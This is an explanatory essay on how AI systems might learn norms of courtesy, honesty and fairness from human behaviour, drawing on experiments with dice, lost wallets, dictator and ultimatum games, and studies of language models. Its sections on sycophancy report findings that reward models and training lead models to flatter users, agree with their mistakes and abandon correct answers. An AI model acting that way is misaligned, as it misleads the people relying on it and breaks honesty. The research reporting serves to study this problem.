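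Considerate action is harder to copy from text. Mary doesn't need to say anything when she takes the Cabernet, and a merging driver can't talk to the driver behind, but their acts are courteous because of how they affect someone else. An assistant that books a colleague for a call at 6 a.m. and adds "I hope this time works for you" is polite but inconsiderate.

Text often omits the information needed to judge how considerate an act was. An email proposing a meeting at 3 p.m. usually doesn't list the sender's other free times or say which would have suited the sender best, so a reader can't tell whether the sender gave anything up. By contrast, cameras above a highway record both a driver's car and the cars around it, so researchers can estimate what other paths the driver could have taken and how much each would have inconvenienced the driver.

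Ratings can also fail to separate polite wording from helpful action. In Zeng and colleagues' example, the polite email to the professor apologizes and proposes a new date, while the curt one does neither. The apology is polite wording, but the date helps the professor plan. If every pair of answers combined the two in this way, an AI could learn from the ratings only their combined weight, not the weight of each.

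Suppose that sum is 4 and *b* is 1. Raters will then prefer the courteous email 98 percent of the time, whether they care only about the apology or only about the date. If they instead have to choose between an apology without a date and a blunt email with one, raters who care only about the apology will choose the apology 98 percent of the time, and those who care only about the date will choose it 2 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the original pairs could make either prediction.

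Developers could write a courtesy term for a scheduling assistant, based on the extra time a booking takes from other people. They would still have to choose a weight, λ, and a default to compare against, such as having no meeting or keeping last week's time. Suppose the 6 a.m. call makes the colleague lose an hour of sleep, and moving it to 9 a.m. would take five minutes of the user's time. If the default is no meeting and the later call takes no extra time from the colleague, the assistant should move the call if λ is greater than 1/12. It would leave the call at 6 a.m. with a λ of 0.05 and move it with a λ of 0.5, but the invitation could be equally polite in both cases.

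## What does this mean for learning honesty in trivial matters?

A passerby who tells a stranger the time has nothing to gain by lying, and making up a time would take more effort than reading it off a watch. Honesty is therefore the slightly easier choice, like returning a tray when the rack is next to free coffee. Years of correct answers would reveal almost nothing about how much the passerby cares about honesty.

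Other trivial questions do tempt people to lie. Someone who gets an ugly sweater from an aunt may say they love it, because the truth would hurt her and the lie harms nobody. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, note that people regularly tell white lies to preserve bonds and avoid conflict. An AI system that learns from such behavior sees many of these lies and can easily conclude, wrongly, that honesty matters little in trivial matters.

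Suppose people who dislike a present admit it 20 percent of the time, and sparing the giver's feelings is worth 5 units to them. In the logit model with *b* at 1, honesty then has a weight of 3.6. An observer who overlooks the giver's feelings and assumes that honesty has no downside will infer a weight of −1.4, which implies that people prefer lying for its own sake. More observations of the same kind would only make the observer more confident in the wrong weight.

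To avoid this mistake, the observer has to recognize why people lie. Language models have had trouble with this. In *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of how well models understand white lies, models could spot a claim that contradicts common knowledge, such as that Santa is real. They did much worse when they had to work out the deception from the situation. They also struggled to identify the kind intention behind a lie unless they could choose it from a list. Newer models may do better.

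### White lies for money

In *White Lies* (2012), Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy measured how reluctant people are to tell harmless lies. They told each of 102 senders that a die had come up 2. Each sender then reported a number to a receiver, who didn't know the result and had to guess it. Both players would get $20 if the receiver guessed 2 and $30 if the receiver guessed anything else. Only the sender knew these payoffs, so a sender could lie to try to earn them both an extra $10. Even so, 35 percent told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying regardless of its consequences.

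But honesty costs a sender the full $10 only if the receiver is sure to believe the message. Suppose the receiver guesses the number in the message with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. A true message leads to a correct guess with probability *q*, and a false one with probability (1 − *q*)/5. The expected cost of honesty in dollars is then

c = 10 × (q − (1 − q)/5) = 12q − 2

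This is $10 if the receiver always follows the message and zero if the receiver follows it one time in six. If the receiver never follows it, the sender gains $2 by telling the truth. (The experimenters paid only one participant in 20, so the real expected amounts were smaller still.)

In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 senders and asked them what they expected the receiver to do. Thirty-two senders (30 percent) told the truth, but 24 of them thought the receiver would choose a different number. Nineteen of those 24 said they had picked their message to earn as much as possible. These 19 were using the truth to mislead the receiver, but an observer who compared messages with die rolls would have counted them as honest. Vanberg estimates that between 6 and 16 percent of the senders may have disliked lying itself, though the estimate relies on a questionnaire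 that offered no reward for accurate answers.

Vanberg then ran a version in which senders could expect receivers to believe them. Thirty-six students played in fixed pairs, and everyone knew that both members of a pair would earn the same amount. Senders lied in all 72 decisions where a wrong guess by the receiver would give each player 12 euros instead of 6, and told the truth in the other 72, where a correct guess paid more. In a similar experiment with 40 people, receivers could announce whether they would follow the message, and every sender chose the message that would then earn the most.

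Taken at face value, these choices suggest that people value honesty less than the extra money. Vanberg suggests that people may instead be committed to honesty in general but make exceptions when it clearly serves no purpose. If so, the lies reflect an exception to the norm, like the one for a diner on crutches, and don't show how much people value honesty in other cases. An observer who saw only the messages and payoffs couldn't tell which explanation was right.

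### Coin flips that nobody else can see

In other experiments, people can lie for money without being caught. A participant rolls a die or flips a coin in private and reports the result, and some reports pay more than others. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they know how often each result should come up in a large group.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It converted the reports to a common scale, on which 0 is the average if everyone tells the truth and 1 is the average if everyone claims the highest payoff. The actual average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a coin flip pays only for heads, an average of 0.234 means about 62 percent of people report heads. Assuming nobody who flips heads reports tails,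 about 23 percent of those who flip tails lie.

The stakes made little difference. The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but an extra dollar changed the average by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and 0.003 in comparisons within them.

A logit model with a fixed weight doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose heads pays $1, tails pays nothing and *b* is 1 per dollar. If 77 percent of the people who flip tails admit it, honesty has a weight of about $2.20. With that weight, only about one in 2,500 of them would admit it if heads paid $10, but the experiments suggest that most still would. If 77 percent still did, an observer who fitted the model to only the $10 flips would infer a weight of about $11.20. People may differ, with some willing to lie for a few cents and others unwilling to lie for $50. Whether or not that is the reason, a weight measured at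 low stakes would greatly underestimate people's honesty at higher ones.

Abeler and colleagues also tested possible motives in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. Participants overstated their results less when the researchers could see the true draw. When the chance of a winning draw rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied after a losing draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying can't explain this increase, because the lie is the same in both cases. However, claiming a win looks less suspicious when wins are common.

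Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. An AI system that learned only from the reports couldn't easily separate these motives. If it learned only to look honest, it would have no reason to tell the truth when nobody can check.

### Lost wallets

People can even become more honest when honesty means giving up more money. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each transparent wallet held a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address, and nearly all held a key. Some also held $13.45, adjusted for local prices. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, a further group held $94.15. The researchers recorded how many of the employees given a wallet contacted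 its owner.

| Money in the wallet | Reported, 40 countries | Reported, US, UK and Poland | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 51% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | not tested | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Employees gave up more by returning a wallet that held money, yet in 38 of the 40 countries they reported such wallets more often than wallets without money. On average, neither the 299 members of the public nor the 279 academic economists who made forecasts expected this. An IRL system that assumed honesty had a fixed weight would make the same mistake.

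Cohn and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Security cameras and bystanders didn't account for the difference, people who reported wallets returned more than 98 percent of the money, and survey respondents didn't expect a larger reward for returning more money. Respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner also played a part, since employees reported wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key.

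On the log-odds scale, the gap between weight and cost in the three countries was −0.16 for wallets without money, 0.45 for wallets with $13.45 and 0.94 for wallets with $94.15. In the logit model, the weight of honesty therefore rose by more than the value people placed on the money. Most employees ignored the wallets without money, which is a minor lapse. A system that learned honesty from those wallets alone would predict that even fewer people would return a wallet with $94.15.

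### Why raters reward small falsehoods

Suppose someone shows an AI model a mediocre poem. One answer calls the poem excellent, and the other politely says it needs work. A rater choosing between them may not notice that the praise is false, or may notice and like it anyway.

Both reactions distort what the reward model learns. Suppose honesty has a weight of 2 for raters who notice the false praise, but only one in ten notices and the rest choose at random. The honest answer then wins 54 percent of the time, and the reward model infers a weight of 0.15. Now suppose the flattering answer is also warmer, and warmth has a weight of 1 for every rater. The honest answer then wins only 32 percent of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.78 below the flattering one, even though raters who notice the falsehood prefer the honest answer 73 percent of the time.

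People tend to like flattery from AI. In a regression in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, rated the answers' quality 0.38 points higher. They also became less inclined to make amends and 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of ratings. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

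Agreeing with someone isn't always flattery, because the person may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI model judge both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They studied crowdworkers' ratings from HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment's ratings from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the rejected one did. In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally.

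| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap at low stakes | Gap at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether a reward model learns to favor flattery depends partly on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between answers to their own questions, so some may vote for the one that agrees with them.

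Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when such ratings produce a reward model that favors agreeing with a user's mistake. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive on average across comparisons. A few strong reactions can therefore outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons and 1 percent of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model favors correction. Raters might react that strongly to a falsehood about medication, but hardly any would to a falsehood about a poem.

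Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

Training a language model on these scores can magnify the preference. Suppose the model initially agrees with a user's mistake 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, where β is the strength of the optimization. The model then agrees 54 percent of the time if β is 1 and 76 percent if β is 2. On prompts where correcting replies score higher, the same training makes the model more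 truthful.

### Flattery learned from demonstrations

Ratings may not be the main source of the problem. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and another how often it took the user's side on matters of opinion. The third measured flattery in personal advice, such as reassuring people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The table averages the three models' scores.

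| Stage of training | Abandons a correct answer | Takes the user's side on opinions | Flatters in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training on text | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After training on preferences | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Final model | 52% | 93% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest change in personal advice came earlier, when the models learned from demonstrations. This fits the concern about learning from behavior, because example answers can teach a model to flatter before preference training begins. Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the relative effects of the two stages may differ in much larger ones. Their results are compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues,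 in which preference training can either increase or decrease sycophancy.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can introduce the same preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasized them. After 1,000 steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Models can also become more agreeable after training is over. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before a question made them wrongly agree about 7 points more often.

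### Can small lapses lead to larger ones?

Praising a bad poem does little harm, but the habit would matter more if it carried over to serious questions. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related possibility by training models to be warmer. They rewrote replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

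The warmer models made more factual errors than the originals. Their error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher across tests of trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also wider than usual when users said they were sad.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The change in errors ranged from a 13-point decrease to a 3-point increase, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why the warmer models did worse. They still did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often.

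The experiment doesn't show that white lies lead to serious deception. The researchers tried to preserve the content of the replies, so they weren't deliberately training the models to lie, and a wrong medical answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on narrow tasks, such as giving bad advice or writing insecure code, caused much broader misbehavior. But bad advice and insecure code can harm the person asking, whereas people usually tell white lies to be kind. A model trained on white lies might learn that falsehoods are acceptable, or only that tact matters more than accuracy when little is at stake.

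Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by training one copy of a model on white lies and another on equally warm but truthful answers. If the first copy then deceived people more often about medicine or money, the lies would be the likely cause, since both copies would have learned the same warmth. Researchers would also need to vary the stakes in the training examples, because a model trained only on harmless lies has no evidence of when people consider lying unacceptable.

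Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreeable answers shrank as the stakes rose in HH-RLHF but grew in Chatbot Arena. A model trained on Chatbot Arena's votes would probably still flatter people when the stakes were high, unless its developers also gave it a written rule against doing so.

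## What does this mean for fairness over small stakes?

Experimenters can easily vary the stakes in a test of fairness by asking people to divide $1 or $1,000. Economists mostly use two games for this. In the dictator game, which Andreoni and Miller adapted, one person divides a sum with someone who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first person (the proposer) offers a share and the second (the responder) accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

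Someone who cared only about money would give nothing as a dictator and accept any positive offer as a responder. Most people don't behave this way. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) summarizes earlier research showing that dictators give away about 28 percent of the money on average, and only 36 percent of them give nothing. Proposers in industrialized societies typically offer 40 to 50 percent. Responders tend to see offers below 20 or 30 percent as unfair and often refuse them.

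### What happens when the stakes rise

Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving, but in the experiments that Larney and colleagues combined, giving a dollar always costs a dollar and only the total changes. Their meta-analysis covers 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants, who all played for real money. They report the effect of stakes as *d*, the difference between the average shares at low and high stakes divided by the standard deviation.

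Ultimatum offers hardly changed as the stakes rose (*d* = 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14). Dictators gave a slightly smaller share of larger sums (*d* = 0.14, interval 0.02 to 0.27). If the shares people give have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.14 is a drop of about 3 points.

The largest sum in the typical dictator study was $20, though. Studies with a wider range of sums tended to find a larger drop in the share offered, and the trend implies a *d* of about 0.44, or 9 percentage points, when the stakes rise a hundredfold. That trend is based on 18 comparisons and is only borderline significant. An online study, *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, found that the share fell in the ultimatum game too, so the evidence on offers isn't entirely consistent.

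In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used much higher stakes in northeast India, ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410). The largest was worth about 200 days' wages. The researchers designed the game to produce many low offers so they could see when people would refuse them. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage, and at the highest stake they refused only one offer in 24.

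Offers fell as well. Larney and colleagues calculate an effect size (*d*) of 0.27, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.62. But the design encouraged low offers, so we can't infer much from it about what people would otherwise offer. In Cameron's Indonesian experiment, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, the stakes reached three times a participant's monthly spending. Responders were again more willing to accept a given percentage, but offers barely changed.

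Refusing an unfair offer costs more as the stakes rise. A responder who turns down 20 percent of $10 gives up $2, but 20 percent of $1,000 is $200, and few people will pay that much to punish a stranger for being unfair.

Proposers' offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer also has a reason to be fair. Suppose responders always accept half of $10 but accept $2 only half the time. A proposer keeps $4 on average by offering $2 and $5 by offering half, so the even split has a compliance cost of −$1. If the total is $1,000 and 95 percent of responders would accept $200, the low offer is worth $760 on average, and the even split costs $260. A proposer who still offers half may care about fairness, or may not want to risk losing so much money. Larney and colleagues think risk aversion may explain why ultimatum offers don't fall much at high stakes.

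### Splitting $1 and splitting $1,000

In the dictator game, a dictator who splits $1 evenly gives up 50 cents, and one who splits $1,000 evenly gives up $500. If people's choices contain no noise, an even split of $1 shows that the dictator puts a weight of at least 50 cents on the fairness norm, and an even split of $1,000 shows a weight of at least $500. Someone with a weight of $5 would therefore split the $1 evenly but keep all of the $1,000.

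This assumes that the weight is a fixed amount of money. A well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI, lets it grow with the sum. For a person who is ahead, the model gives

U = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other person's payoff)

Here β measures how much the person dislikes being ahead. Keeping all of a sum *S* is worth *S* − β*S* to them, and splitting it evenly is worth *S*/2. The norm weight is therefore β*S* and the compliance cost is *S*/2, so the person splits the money if β is greater than one half, whatever the sum. Under this model, an observer learns as much about β from seeing someone split $1 as from seeing them split $1,000.

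Suppose an AI system watches people divide $1, and 60 percent split it evenly while the rest keep it all. In the logit model with *b* at 1 per dollar, a fixed weight of 91 cents fits this behavior. A weight of 0.91 times the sum fits it equally well, as does a third version in which people think in percentages and the noise in their choices also grows with the sum. The table shows what each version predicts for larger sums.

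| Assumption | Split $1 | Split $4 | Split $10 | Split $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 60% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Weight grows with the sum | 60% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Weight and noise both grow with the sum | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The system can't tell which row is right from $1 splits alone, however many it sees. The dictator experiments come closest to the last row, with a slight decline. Refusals in the ultimatum game look more like the first row, because people rarely refuse when refusing would cost them a lot of money. A system that applied the same rule to both games would get at least one wrong.

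### Why people split small sums evenly

Someone who splits a dollar may care about a norm of equal sharing, may split things out of habit, or may want to look fair. The 50 cents may also mean nothing to them, in which case following the norm costs them very little, and they might split the dollar or keep it on a whim.

Raising the stakes helps test this last explanation. People who don't care about 50 cents usually care about $50, so if indifference were the main reason for sharing, dictators should become much less generous as the sum grows. The small decline in the meta-analysis suggests that indifference isn't the main reason, at least for the modest sums in most of the studies.

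Experimenters can use anonymity to test whether people want to look fair. Dictators gave less in studies with stricter anonymity than in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. Experimenters can also hide the size of the total from the responder. An offer of $3 looks fair to someone who thinks the proposer has $6, even if the proposer really has $20. Larney and colleagues cite studies in which proposers offer less when the responder doesn't know the total. But responders also accept less in that case, so even a proposer who didn't care about looking fair would have a reason to offer less.

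Another design gives dictators a way to avoid the choice. A dictator with $10 can take $9 and leave, and the other person never learns that there was money to share. Someone who only wants money will stay and keep all $10, and someone who wants the other person to have half will stay and give it. Neither motive seems to explain why some people give up a dollar to leave. They may dislike looking selfish, or they may think they owe a share only if they play. The second motive is respect for a norm, so this design doesn't fully separate respect for norms from concern about appearances.

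Changing who starts with the money can reveal habits and the influence of defaults. In a taking game, the other person starts with the money, and the dictator decides how much to take. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) combined 39 experiments covering 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left the other person more than they gave in the usual version, where the dictator starts with the money. A norm that concerns only the final division can't explain this difference. People may think taking is worse than not giving, or they may tend to leave things as they are.

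The starting point may also change how people respond to stakes. One experiment in Bangladesh, included in the meta-analysis by Larney and colleagues, compared sums worth about one day's wages and 100 days' wages. Dictators gave a much smaller share of the larger sum (*d* = 1.10), but the stakes made no clear difference when dictators took money instead of giving it (*d* = −0.10). Each version had only 45 participants, so the contrast is uncertain.

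People in dictator games also give less if they earned the money themselves. Someone who halved every sum out of habit wouldn't make that distinction, so at least some people seem to follow a more detailed norm about who deserves what.

Researchers can also ask people directly what they consider appropriate. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), the estimated ratings for dictators were −0.75 for giving nothing, 0.78 for an even split of five units each, and 0.37 for giving seven. People disapproved of selfishness but preferred an even split to a more generous one. Such ratings show what the norm requires, but not how much anyone would give up to follow it.

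### When language models divide money

A language model that divides an imaginary $10 gives up nothing, and would give up nothing if the sum were larger. Its choice shows what it has learned to say about fair division, but isn't evidence that it would accept a loss to be fair. If it divides a user's real money, the user bears the cost.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the dictator game, using ten neutral wordings and varying the amount, the unit of money and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). Most models split the money evenly, and those that didn't usually gave away more than half.

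People tend to become slightly less generous as the sum grows. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split whatever the amount, while Gemini became more generous with larger sums.

Models can also give generously as dictators but accept almost any offer as responders. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play each role 100 times with $100. As a dictator, it gave away $50 every time, and as a responder, it was always willing to accept $1. Someone who took the even splits as evidence of a strong commitment to fairness would have expected it to refuse such a low offer.

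How fairly a model behaves also depends on its version and the company that trained it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that Anthropic's offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models at the time offered less. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, cites a study in which models' ultimatum results became less like people's and closer to what theory predicts for selfish players as the models' reasoning ability rose.

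A study of a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tests the effect of stakes more directly. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Depending on the factor, Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27 and 91 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between 37 and 45 percent. The same change in stakes often made one model cooperate more and another less.

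Some of this probably has little to do with stakes. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when their instructions called them selfish than when the instructions called them cooperative. The experiment can't separate the effect of payoff size from the effect of how the numbers were written, such as whether they contained decimals.

### Does their fairness survive a change of wording?

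Small changes to a prompt's wording or answer format can alter how a model divides money. In the study by Einwiller and colleagues, Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin" for the currency. Wang and colleagues found that listing the possible answers, instead of letting models write in a number, significantly changed the results for 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision. Yet when GPT-4o divided points with someone else at 25 different exchange rates, its choices were almost perfectly consistent with a single set of preferences. A researcher could fit a precise norm weight to those choices and still mispredict the model's answer to a differently worded question.

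Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured this problem in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* by describing each of seven economic games in 40 ways that left the payoffs unchanged. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted its choices from the payoffs under some of the descriptions. They then compared how well it predicted choices under a new description with how well a formula fitted directly to that description did. The gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. This is a worst-case measure, so it doesn't show how many dollars the offers moved.

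Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap across all the games but increased it by 0.09 in the ultimatum game. The four models that played every game were fairly small or old. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did well in three games, none of which involved dividing money.

The effect of defaults is just as sensitive to wording. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes games in which models draw on a shared resource or contribute to a group. Models were more likely to choose an amount if it was already filled in, but a trivial rewording could almost eliminate this effect. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that both people and models approve of fewer allocations when asked whether each is "fair" rather than "acceptable", although models with advanced reasoning were less affected.

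Wording is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that gave away 46 percent on average in the dictator game, but 22 percent when the prompt called it selfish. They identified patterns of internal activity that distinguished selfish from generous prompts, and found that strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how much the model gave. Doing so also changed its behavior in other games. When the model could invest money with a partner, it invested 16 percent normally, 43 percent with the generous pattern strengthened and 3 percent with it reversed. The model therefore has some internal basis for generosity that several games share, even if the wording affects how strongly it influences the model's choices.

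### Taking turns

People also share by taking turns, and they usually give up little each time. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose between a larger and a smaller reward, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one. Over many rounds, the fair and efficient solution is to alternate who takes the larger reward. In experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone, human pairs did this more often when they could see which reward the other was approaching, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

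A single round would reveal little about a norm such as taking turns, because a player who takes the smaller reward may only want to avoid a clash. Some tests of language models have a similar limitation. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had pairs of models repeatedly play a game in which both do better by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to. But a pair can coordinate perfectly by choosing one player's favorite every time, so a researcher would have to check whose favorite was chosen in each round to know whether the models were taking turns.

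## Do reactions to violations teach an AI more than compliance does?

People's choices reveal little about a norm that is easy to follow, but people also react when someone breaks one. A *sanction* is a reaction that penalizes a violation, such as a frown, a scolding or exclusion from a group. When the diner in the cafeteria scolds the man for leaving his tray on the table, the newcomer learns that leaving it there was wrong, whether the rack was beside the exit or four minutes away.

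Sanctions are also the best evidence that the Awá's arrow-making customs are rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe one man who uses brightly colored feathers and makes arrows 2.3 meters long, when the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7 meters. Other villagers mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with them. A visitor who watched only the other men could have mistaken their dark feathers for a fashion.

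Some made-up figures show how much a sanction can add. Suppose again that the rack is beside the exit, and that 98 percent of diners use it if there is a norm and 80 percent if there isn't. Suppose also that someone objects to an abandoned tray 20 percent of the time if there is a norm and 1 percent of the time if there isn't, since a few people scold strangers for no good reason. One scolding then favors a norm by 20 to 1. The newcomer would have to see 15 different people return their trays to get evidence that strong. The abandoned tray itself favors the absence of a norm by 10 to 1, so the abandonment and the scolding together favor a norm by 2 to 1.

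A scolding is also some evidence of how much the norm matters. Most people find it unpleasant to confront a stranger, so a diner who does it suggests by her action that she cares enough about the norm to put up with the unpleasantness, even if returning a tray takes no effort. But she may enjoy telling people off, or hold others to a standard she ignores herself.

But people seldom break a norm they find easy to follow. In this example, 2 percent of diners leave their trays and one in five of those gets a scolding, so the newcomer would see a scolding about once in 250 meals. If the rack were far away and 10 percent of diners left their trays, the newcomer would see one about once in 50.

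### Learning from people who comply

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) argue in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* that learning from violations is difficult, if not impossible, where nearly everyone complies. Their program instead infers an agent's goal from its actions and lists the other plans that would have achieved it. Anything in those plans that agents never do becomes a possible prohibition, and anything they always do becomes a possible obligation. For example, if travelers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a rule against it.

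The travelers may also avoid London because another route is cheaper. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for differences in cost, so it can misclassify a sensible choice as a norm. In the method's basic form, a single violation also permanently removes a real obligation from the list. A second version counts how often each possible norm seems to hold and keeps those above a threshold. In an unpublished test of a simpler version on a simulated road network, the program identified the prohibited and required places when every driver complied, but it also listed many false obligations when it had data from only a few trips.

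*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that takes into account the reward agents give up to follow a norm. The learner estimates how others would act if they cared only about their own rewards, and how they would act if they also followed a particular norm. It then updates its belief in the norm by Bayes' rule, assuming that agents choose according to the logit model. An agent that walks around a neighbor's apples when it could have eaten them therefore provides evidence of a norm. The learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can combine evidence from several agents.

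Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulated world where agents pick apples, and the apples grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the river. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's land. The learner started with a list of 68 possible norms and watched for 300 steps without seeing any sanctions. By the end, it had learned 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it believed in were real. Earlier systems that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. Oldenburg and Tan's learner had the advantage of a list of candidates and a model of how the other agents plan.

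Two of the learner's mistakes involve how easy a norm is to follow. It sometimes inferred that moving was banned whenever the river was more than 55 percent dirty. Nobody broke this imaginary rule, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The learner also largely missed a real norm that required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4.

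Sanctions could have corrected both mistakes. Nobody would scold an agent for walking beside a dirty river, but a cleaner might well complain about a farmer who didn't pay.

The same difficulty appeared when Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents, over several generations, with new ones that knew no norms. A ban on picking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to a single role often disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each newcomer had only one agent in the same role to watch.

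### Language models as newcomers

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn norms by watching a community and its sanctions. They invented 50 arbitrary norms so that models couldn't rely on their training. One norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, another forbids moving on every third turn, and others set the shape of a queue or assign seats by shirt color.

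A language model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. For 200 steps, the newcomer pursues its own goals, watches the others, and updates a written description of the norm. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The newcomer then uses its last description in a set of test episodes. In each episode, it has to reach two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, without breaking the norm.

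At least one of the other agents ignores the norm during the learning phase, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. This removes the shortage of sanctions that Oren and Meneguzzi describe.

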